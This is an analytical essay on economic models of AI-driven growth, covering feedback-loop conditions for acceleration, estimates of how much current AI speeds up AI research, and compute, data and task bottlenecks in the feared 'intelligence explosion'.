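If both grow, software by 10% a year and hardware by 9.05%, the yearly addition to software grows by 0.6 × 10% + 0.5 × 9.05% = 10.53%, and the addition to hardware by 9.53%. Each addition grows 1.05 times as fast as the stock it adds to, so both growth rates rise. The factor 1.05 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Growth rates that start in a different ratio move towards this one. If hardware began at only 5%, the addition to hardware would grow by 7.5% and the addition to software by 8.5%. Hardware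 growth would speed up and software growth would slow down until the ratio of software growth to hardware growth was close to 10 to 9.

If the dominant eigenvalue is above 1, growth accelerates. At exactly 1 it is steady, and below 1 it fades. For two stocks whose own effects, a and d, are both below 1, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 when

b × c > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here b and c are the cross effects, and their product is the strength of the loop from software to hardware and back. The right-hand side combines the two shortfalls. In the example, 0.25 exceeds 0.20, so growth accelerates even though each loop is too weak to cause this alone. With cross effects of 0.4 each, the product is 0.16, the eigenvalue is 0.95 and growth slows. If better chips helped software research but better software did nothing for chips, the product would be zero, however much chips helped software.

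Growth accelerates very slowly when the eigenvalue is only slightly above 1. In the equation dx/dt = g x^(1+ε), ε is the eigenvalue minus 1. If software growth starts at 10% a year, an eigenvalue of 1.05 leads to a singularity in about 190 years. Cross effects of 0.7 would raise the eigenvalue to 1.25 and shorten the time to about 40 years.

The matrix also leaves out delays. Ord lists feedback loops ranging from AI fine-tuning its own weights to AI developing new ways to make chips, and expects many of them to take months or years per round. A matrix with a strong hardware loop can therefore exaggerate how soon better software leads to better chips.

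### An economy with several kinds of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply this test to a whole economy. They call any super-exponential growth "explosive", whatever its speed. Each research sector in their model has its own semi-endogenous idea equation, and progress or automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive. People and AI divide the tasks in each sector. The supply of AI labour grows as software and chips improve and as higher output pays for more chips.

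Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that whether growth accelerates depends on only three things: labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Growth accelerates if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In their calibration, if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, that share needs to exceed only 13%.

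A simplified version of the model gives nearly the same number. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. With Cobb-Douglas functions, effective labour in each sector rises by f%. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply a return to research of about 5 for chips, compared with 0.32 for the whole economy. Recent trends suggest a return of about 1 for AI software. The table adds up the eventual effects of the extra AI labour on its own supply, with labour's share of income at 65%.

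| Channel | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|
| Better software | 1 × f |
| Better chips | 5 × f |
| Better technology elsewhere, which raises output and chip purchases | 0.5 × f |
| More work done in production, which does the same | 1 × f |
| Total | 7.5 × f |

The value in the third row is 0.32/0.65 because people reinvest part of the extra output in ordinary capital. Growth accelerates if a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1%, which requires f to be above 1/7.5, or 13.3%.

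Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total because its historical returns are high. In this simplified version, automating a given share of chip research strengthens the feedback loop five times as much as automating the same share of production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in their column. Either way, the 13% threshold depends heavily on returns to chip research staying as high as they were during decades of rapid miniaturisation.

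Below the threshold, long-run growth still depends on human population growth, and AI multiplies the rate. In the simplified model, automating a share f of tasks multiplies long-run output growth by (1−f)/(1−7.5f).

| Share of tasks automated in every sector | Long-run output growth, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 12% | 8.8 times |
| 13.3% and above | no steady rate |

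The full model behaves similarly. Davidson and colleagues find that 8% automation doubles long-run growth, and 13% makes growth accelerate without limit. Small errors in measuring the automated share would therefore greatly change predicted growth near the threshold.

The real threshold is probably higher than 13%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over far more than that share of US business tasks between 1950 and 2000, and growth did not take off. The comparison is loose, because most of those machines were not computers that could help design better computers. The Cobb-Douglas form also rules out weak links, which are tasks that limit total output however much the other tasks produce. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, and that AI-driven growth would trail off unless machines kept taking over new tasks quickly enough.

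### A singularity within six years

Davidson and his co-authors also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The simulated economy, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years.

The simplified sum helps to explain why. Fully automated software research contributes 1 × 1, which is exactly the threshold. The 5% automation in other sectors adds 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. If the return to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93 and growth would not accelerate. The result therefore depends on the other sectors, even though AI does very little of their work, and on the return to software research, which is uncertain.

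The date is so close because AI progress is already fast. According to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues, the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Software efficiency therefore roughly triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. In the one-equation model, with that starting rate and an ε of only 0.15, the singularity is six years away. With the same ε and a starting rate of 3%, typical of a whole economy, it would be more than 200 years away.

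The six years are counted from when software research is fully automated, not from 2026. The simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks that the same economists consider important, including possible waits for the computing power AI researchers need to run experiments.

Some omissions make the model understate the feedback. Ord observes that this kind of model starts with AI that is as good at research as a person and then makes it cheaper to run, so the amount of AI labour grows rapidly but its intelligence does not. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because AI companies would also use the extra labour to make AI more intelligent. He is right that this would strengthen the feedback, but each round would still take a minimum amount of time.

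### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

The simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure how much current AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Their main model holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed and follows a single loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms.

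They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. Capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Progress then accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

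On a steady path, the return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They base the efficiency figure on a 2024 study of language models, and the effort figure on estimates that staff at leading AI companies have doubled or tripled each year and that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold.

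How much capability responds to efficiency is estimated by regressing ECI scores on the computing power used to train each model. If capability is the exponential of the ECI score, the elasticity is 6.5, so doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points to the score and tripling it adds about 7. Using this estimate for efficiency assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same as the additional computing it replaces.

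The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, where x is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. It holds when x is above 0.154, or about 15%. An additional point requires about 15% better algorithms, which, with r = 1, require about 15% more research effort. If each point adds at least that much effort, the increase is enough to reach the next point. If it adds less, progress slows unless companies hire more people or buy more chips.

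Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which they place one point apart. At that distance, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. In Epoch AI's August 2026 scores, the models are about two points apart, at 156.3 and 158.3, which raises the required gain to about 35%. The ratio between effort and points is the same, but small revisions to the index can change the result when the two models' scores are so close.

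### How a fourfold speed-up becomes 9%

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response by comparing two dates. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly find that AI made software engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down, so the calculation assumes no speed-up at that date. In 2026, Anthropic engineers who answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over the same period, the ECI score rose by 16 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8.

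If each point multiplies productivity by the same factor, that factor is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

This is the 9% estimate. At the threshold of 15% per point, 16 points would have produced a speed-up of more than ninefold.

The calculation combines a survey about Mythos Preview with a score for a different model, Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview is as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI scores at 161.0, the gap is 19 points and the estimate falls to 7.5%.

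A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the fourfold figure measures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for not clarifying this publicly, and its author would expect full automation of AI research much sooner if the gain were real. Engineers may overestimate how much a tool helps them, or use it for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Anthropic does not expect fourfold productivity to make progress four times as fast, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its safety report on Mythos Preview.

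Even if engineers do work four times as fast, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour's exponent in research is also a third, fourfold labour raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over 16 points, that is an increase of only 2.9% per point.

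These corrections all lower the estimate, but an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither of those early models could do much useful research.

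A second method avoids surveys. It estimates the response as the product of two factors: the percentage of additional AI researcher copies that one more point is worth, and the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Data from 2023 suggest that a point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. AI companies do not publish the budget share, but if it were 10%, the response would be between 1.5% and 3% per point. For the response to reach 15%, companies would have to spend about half of their research budget on running AI researchers, even if a point were worth 30% more copies. The method is limited by its old data, but its answer is much closer to the corrected estimate of 2.9% than to 9%.

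### The threshold is uncertain too

The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on model size and on whether the estimate covers all stages of development or only initial training. The table shows the resulting threshold if research effort still triples each year and a point still requires the same algorithmic improvement.

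| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required response per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, initial training) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models, initial training) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the main calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, the original 9% estimate is above the threshold. The conclusion that current feedback is too weak is therefore less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. However, the highest estimate of algorithmic progress is the most recent one, and research effort has probably also grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the return to research would again be 1 and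 the threshold would be 15%.

The estimates behind the first two rows also suggest that many algorithmic improvements work best, or only, in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. In that model, automated research on a fixed stock of chips soon stops making AI more capable. More optimistically, they suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because computing power was growing, and that an AI restricted to a fixed amount of it might look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs.

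Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the arguments for an early end to acceleration overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration and the six-year simulation are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. With fully automated software research, a 1% rise in efficiency gives a company 1% more AI research labour. In the calibration, the same rise increases research effort by about 0.56%, the product of the response per point and 6.5. If human labour is only a third of research effort, the increase is about 0.19%. So current feedback is between about a fifth and just over half as strong as with full automation.

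### Do newer models change the estimate?

Newer models raise the capability score, but they change the 9% figure only if research effort rises either more or less than proportionally. Claude Fable 5 scores 2.7 points above Opus 4.8 in Epoch AI's table. For progress to sustain itself, that gain alone would have to raise research effort by about 50%.

Other results give only indirect evidence of how large the gain was. In a June 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model remained well below the company's human engineers in automated AI research, and that the model's abilities were on the expected trendline. METR's tests supported this. That makes a sudden increase in feedback unlikely, although a trendline that was already steep would be compatible with gradually strengthening feedback.

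Earlier comparisons suggest such a gradual rise. In one comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. *Section 2* also describes a test in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Neither result measures how much faster Anthropic's research as a whole became.

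Faster growth in capability scores does not settle the question either. According to the same summary, Anthropic's ECI scores have recently risen 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic attributed this to advances by its human researchers and found that early claims of large gains due to AI did not hold up. The company has the best information, but it is judging its own product. An outside estimate would require data on how the company's research output changed from one model to the next.

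### Loops through revenue and running costs

The main calibration excludes the effect of better AI on a company's income. Cunningham and colleagues add this in a larger model, in which revenue pays for more computing power and data. Acceleration then requires the sum of three parts to exceed 1:

- the original loop through better algorithms
- a loop in which revenue pays for more training computing and data, which make AI more capable directly
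- a loop in which revenue pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

In the calibration, the first part is about 0.56. Suppose, as an invented example, that improving AI as much as 1% more training computing would raises revenue by 0.3%, and that the company spends all the extra revenue in the same proportions as before. The second part is then 0.3, even without additional data. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, the third part is 0.2. The total is 1.06, so the combined system accelerates, although the algorithm loop alone would fade.

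Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this larger condition, and they expect economic loops to be slower. A company can deploy a better algorithm within weeks, but it may take years to earn the revenue, order the chips and build a data centre. AI companies also currently depend more on investors than on revenue. Investors can supply money before customers do, but they can also withdraw it.

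Another loop involves the cost of running AI. More efficient software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, who can improve both training and running efficiency. As in the two-stock example, these loops could accelerate together even if neither could alone. But a METR experiment suggests that extra AI researchers currently add little. AI agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer.

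Acceleration could also be temporary because AI improves some algorithms more than others. If training requires two processes that each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost roughly halves, and further progress on that process saves almost nothing. Some algorithms also have a limit to how much they can improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

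### Faster AI progress without faster growth

An AI that gets better at AI research may not improve as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities enter the core feedback loop. An AI could become extremely good at shortening training runs while improving slowly at running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract.

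Broad capabilities accelerate only if algorithms improve at an accelerating rate and each improvement continues to carry over to other work. Suppose the total feedback on algorithms is 1.2, above the 1 needed for acceleration. If every 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency reduces the carry-over by 0.3%, the figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms then improve ever faster, but growth in broad capabilities slows.

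The evidence so far fits a narrow acceleration in AI progress better than a broad one. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train AI by trial and error. Tasks without such checks may not have seen the same speed-up. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new jobs from very few examples.

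Even without weak links, AI has a limited early effect on output if only a small share of tasks is automated. In the six-year simulation, AI does 5% of production tasks. With labour's share of income at 65%, AI labour has an exponent of about 0.03 in the production function, so a thousandfold increase in AI labour would directly raise output by only 25%. Reinvestment and better technology would add to this, but AI could improve dramatically for years before economic growth looked unusual.

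In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Executives' expectations are weak evidence about a technology that changes this quickly. Output statistics also miss some of AI's benefits, since users value chatbots at considerably more than they pay for them, according to another study cited in the same paper. But a much larger effect on measured output would require AI to do a larger share of the work outside software.

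## Experiments, computing power and data as limits on research

An AI company that automates research gains many AI researchers, but they still need chips to test their ideas. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these tests, as distinct from the power used to run the AI researchers or train the model that the company will release. If AI labour grew a thousandfold while experimental compute stayed the same, progress could speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

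### More researchers on the same chips

Let research effort, R, be a CES function of the two inputs:

R = [a E^ρ + (1−a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is experimental compute, L is cognitive work by people and AI, and a is the weight on computing. In this section, σ measures how easily cognitive work replaces experiments. σ is high if researchers can learn as much by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and zero if every idea needs a full-sized test. The table shows research effort as cognitive work increases, with E fixed at 1 and equal weights on E and L.

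| Cognitive work | σ = 0 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 1 million | 1 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

If λ = 1, algorithms initially improve faster by the same multiple. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. A σ of that size would therefore limit the speed-up to about sixfold, however many AI researchers a company had.

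Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research than the manufacturing estimates suggest. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI labour could grow by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey answered by eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Firms also reorganise production over time around whatever has become abundant, and automated researchers might do this in days or weeks.

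Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would become a serious limit only late in the process. It tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year and without more hardware, better algorithms could improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

The criticism of the manufacturing estimates is convincing, but it does not show what σ is for AI research. The preferred range rests largely on a judgement that a ceiling below 10, or even 30, is implausibly low. Small differences within that range also matter earlier than Forethought suggests. After a thousandfold rise in cognitive work, research effort is three times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83. The ceilings also depend on the weights. If researchers' pay is a third of research costs, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71.

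### What a self-sustaining loop requires

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when better algorithms could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, AI can fully replace human researchers, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. With r = λ/(1−φ) as the return to research, the conditions are:

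| Substitution between cognitive work and computing | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1−a) r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, experiments are not essential, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to AI labour. When σ equals 1, only the share of research that is cognitive work contributes to the loop. If computing's weight is two thirds, r has to exceed 3, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 in their calibration. When σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and growth fades unless φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough to make progress accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

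The last condition assumes that better algorithms do not allow more experiments. Forethought objects that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Cognitive work and experiments then both double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition becomes r > 1 again.

This objection fails if useful experiments have to keep pace with the best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure the number of frontier experiments, N:

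N = x E/T

T is the computing power a company uses to train its models, and x is how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms increase E and T by the same proportion, so N stays the same. A company with a fixed number of chips could raise N only by training smaller models or learning to extrapolate from smaller tests.

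### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that AI itself did no research work in those years. A company that minimises its costs will respond to relative prices according to

log(E/L) = σ log(w/p) + constant

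where w is the wage and p the price of computing power. As in ordinary production, σ measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to their relative price. Each company has its own constant (a firm fixed effect), so lasting differences in productivity between companies do not affect the estimate. The result is a σ of 2.58, which means that cognitive work replaces computing easily.

Counting frontier experiments instead of raw computing adds a term to the equation:

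log(E/L) = σ log(w/p) + (1−σ) log T + constant

The estimate then drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more frontier experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold relative to wages, and a company responds by using 380 times as much experimental compute per employee. Measured in raw computing, this is a very strong response to price, and σ is 2.58. But suppose the company's training compute also grew 380-fold. A frontier experiment now uses 380 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 38 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, so it has not replaced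 them with relatively cheaper researchers, and σ is zero.

Better price data would not settle which description is right, because the figures for companies' experimental compute are assumed. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong, since a constant ratio of experimental to training compute means that the number of frontier experiments never changes.

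They also point out that adding training compute to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw computing is the right measure. This is weaker evidence against the estimate of 2.58 than it would normally be, because they calculated experimental compute from training compute, which therefore appears on both sides of the equation. Once the equation includes training compute, the estimate of σ depends entirely on how the number of employees varied with prices.

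The frontier estimate stays near or below zero in all of the paper's checks. The other estimate is less stable than the paper's summary suggests. It is 2.3 for DeepMind alone, 1.5 for the years from 2020, and 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. Only the last value is below the threshold of 1, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Both estimates are weak evidence about σ because the data cover only four companies and the headcounts include sales and office staff.

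Forethought uses historical evidence to argue against the claim that algorithmic progress requires near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI computing power, so fewer such experiments have been possible. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This argument depends on what measures of algorithmic progress capture, and part of the measured progress may come from the growth of training runs.

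### Algorithms that need larger training runs

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a study of language models, which found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much computing each one saved. All the tested improvements together, including the change of basic design described below, reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Multiplying the individual savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements combined achieved only 7.9. A large team of AI researchers that found many small improvements could likewise gain less than its individual results suggest.

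Much of the missing progress appears only at larger scale. Before 2017, language models typically used a design called the LSTM, which processes text word by word. The Transformer, which most current models use, processes many words at once. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating these results to the large training runs of 2023 gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

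Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computing power between larger models and more training data, contributes a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. The product of all the factors is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of its logarithm.

The result depends on a very long extrapolation, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction, and the two improvements still accounted for most of the gain. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Their evidence also ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. The general finding still matters for growth models, which usually assume that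 a better algorithm multiplies the value of any amount of computing.

The formula for that assumption is C = A·T. In the extreme model of Cunningham and colleagues, it is instead

C = min(A, T)·T

C is AI capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise C only until A equals T.

| A | T | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
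| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

The first two rows resemble the past, when algorithms and training compute grew together, and both formulas fit equally well. The last two resemble automated research on a fixed stock of chips, where a hundredfold improvement in algorithms either raises capability a hundredfold or has no effect until training compute grows, depending on the formula.

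Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of Transformers trained with ever more computing power improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even if nobody changes the algorithm. Relative to a simpler Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and shows no progress. Steady measured progress is therefore compatible with a shortage of new ideas or of experiments to test them, which weakens the argument that progress continued while frontier experiments became scarcer.

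Scale dependence also makes x, the ability to extrapolate from small tests, harder to raise. Some of the most valuable inventions show little benefit in small experiments, and some might make a small model worse, so AI researchers with limited computing power might discard them. They could instead look for algorithms suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent, but nobody knows how much progress that approach could produce.

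### Spurts that run out

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect could be short. In their example of a training process with two necessary parts, the costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, and A is overall efficiency. AI improves only A₂. If each part initially accounts for half of the cost, overall efficiency can at most double.

The acceleration ends well before that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% rise in A₂ speeds up further work on it by 0.5%, and that each 1% rise in overall efficiency adds another 2.5% by making AI more capable. At the start, half of any gain in A₂ passes through to overall efficiency, so the feedback adds up to 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. But the share that passes through is also falling by 0.5% for each 1% rise in A₂, which reduces the total to 1.25. Overall progress accelerates because this exceeds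 1. By the time A₂ has risen by a third, the total has fallen to 1 and the acceleration ends, with overall efficiency only 14% higher.

A new spurt could begin if AI became good at improving the first part. That may take longer, because AI improves fastest where it can check results cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models cheaper to run than in designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. Yet Gundlach and colleagues, in their reconstruction, attribute 72% of the progress to a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer. AI might therefore help least with new architectures, the kind of invention that has mattered most, at least until it can judge them without large experiments.

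### Data as another input

Training also needs data. Under Chinchilla scaling, developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a hundredfold rise in training compute requires about ten times as much data. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. At that pace, data needs roughly double every year. If the data supply cannot keep up and nothing replaces it, additional compute and better algorithms will both improve AI capabilities less.

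Researchers disagree about how close this limit is. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress mostly allows a model to learn more from each example, which has the same effect as more data and would postpone a shortage. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues instead that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Gundlach and colleagues report mixed figures. In one large comparison, the amount of computing a model needed differed by no more than a factor of three across most of the older web datasets, while the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

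Filtering out low-quality web pages probably improves training data only once, but companies can keep making new exercises for the later stages of training, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. AI could help design these exercises. Investment and automated research could then increase the supply of data, most easily in fields such as programming where a computer can mark the answers. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the supply is growing.

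### Bottlenecks among research tasks

Outside AI, research also needs microscopes, clinical trials and buildings. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task model to a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many research tasks, some for machines and some for people. The laboratory can move money to whichever tasks hold it back. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that now take up a share s of spending, research speeds up by a factor of

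(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. This is the formula for an economy that spreads its freed inputs over all the remaining tasks. Benjamin Jones prefers σ = 0.5 and takes a third of US research spending as machines' share. Infinitely good machines would then speed up research only 2.25-fold. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, the gain is 1.44-fold.

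Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks from people.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These upper limits assume infinitely capable machines. Even with such machines, research would speed up tenfold only if AI took over about half of human research tasks. If AI took over 80% of them, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. But automating more tasks has limited value unless machines also improve. If machines now do half of all research tasks and took over the rest without improving, research would speed up only 2.25-fold.

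All of these figures are for the initial speed-up, which fades if φ is below 1. They also depend on σ, and the main evidence for a value of 0.5 is a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. That study used differences among people in research teams, not among machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. The right value probably varies by field. Software research consists almost entirely of cognitive work and computing, while a new drug still has to be tested in animals and people.

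### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

The table also illustrates Davidson and colleagues' reply that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. Every time the share of tasks left to people halves, the maximum speed-up quadruples. If the share halved every two years, the maximum would double every year, and it would rise faster still if automation sped up. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress depends both on automating more tasks and on AI becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does, and the slower of the two sets the pace.

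The reply is strong for tasks that people do now, such as choosing which experiments to run, but weaker for the experiments themselves. AI can design a better test or stop a failing one early, but however capable it becomes, it cannot replace the chips that experiments run on. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive work and experiments is well below 1, research also needs a growing supply of computing power, which in the model of Davidson and colleagues comes from better chips and higher output.

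A large AI workforce might also run out of useful ways to divide the work. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when there are very many of them, because researchers need different tasks they can do at the same time, with results they can then combine. The author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but probably with a delay.

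### Experiments that could measure substitution

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing evidence is weaker than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it. The most direct experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest two cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

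Asking managers about the effect of doubling cognitive work would probably not reveal much about σ. With equal weights and constant computing, doubling cognitive work raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Few managers could estimate the effect precisely enough to distinguish these cases. A tenfold increase would make them much easier to distinguish, since research effort would rise to 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 times its original level. Companies can hardly expand a human team tenfold for an experiment, but they can run ten times as many AI researchers if they have enough chips.

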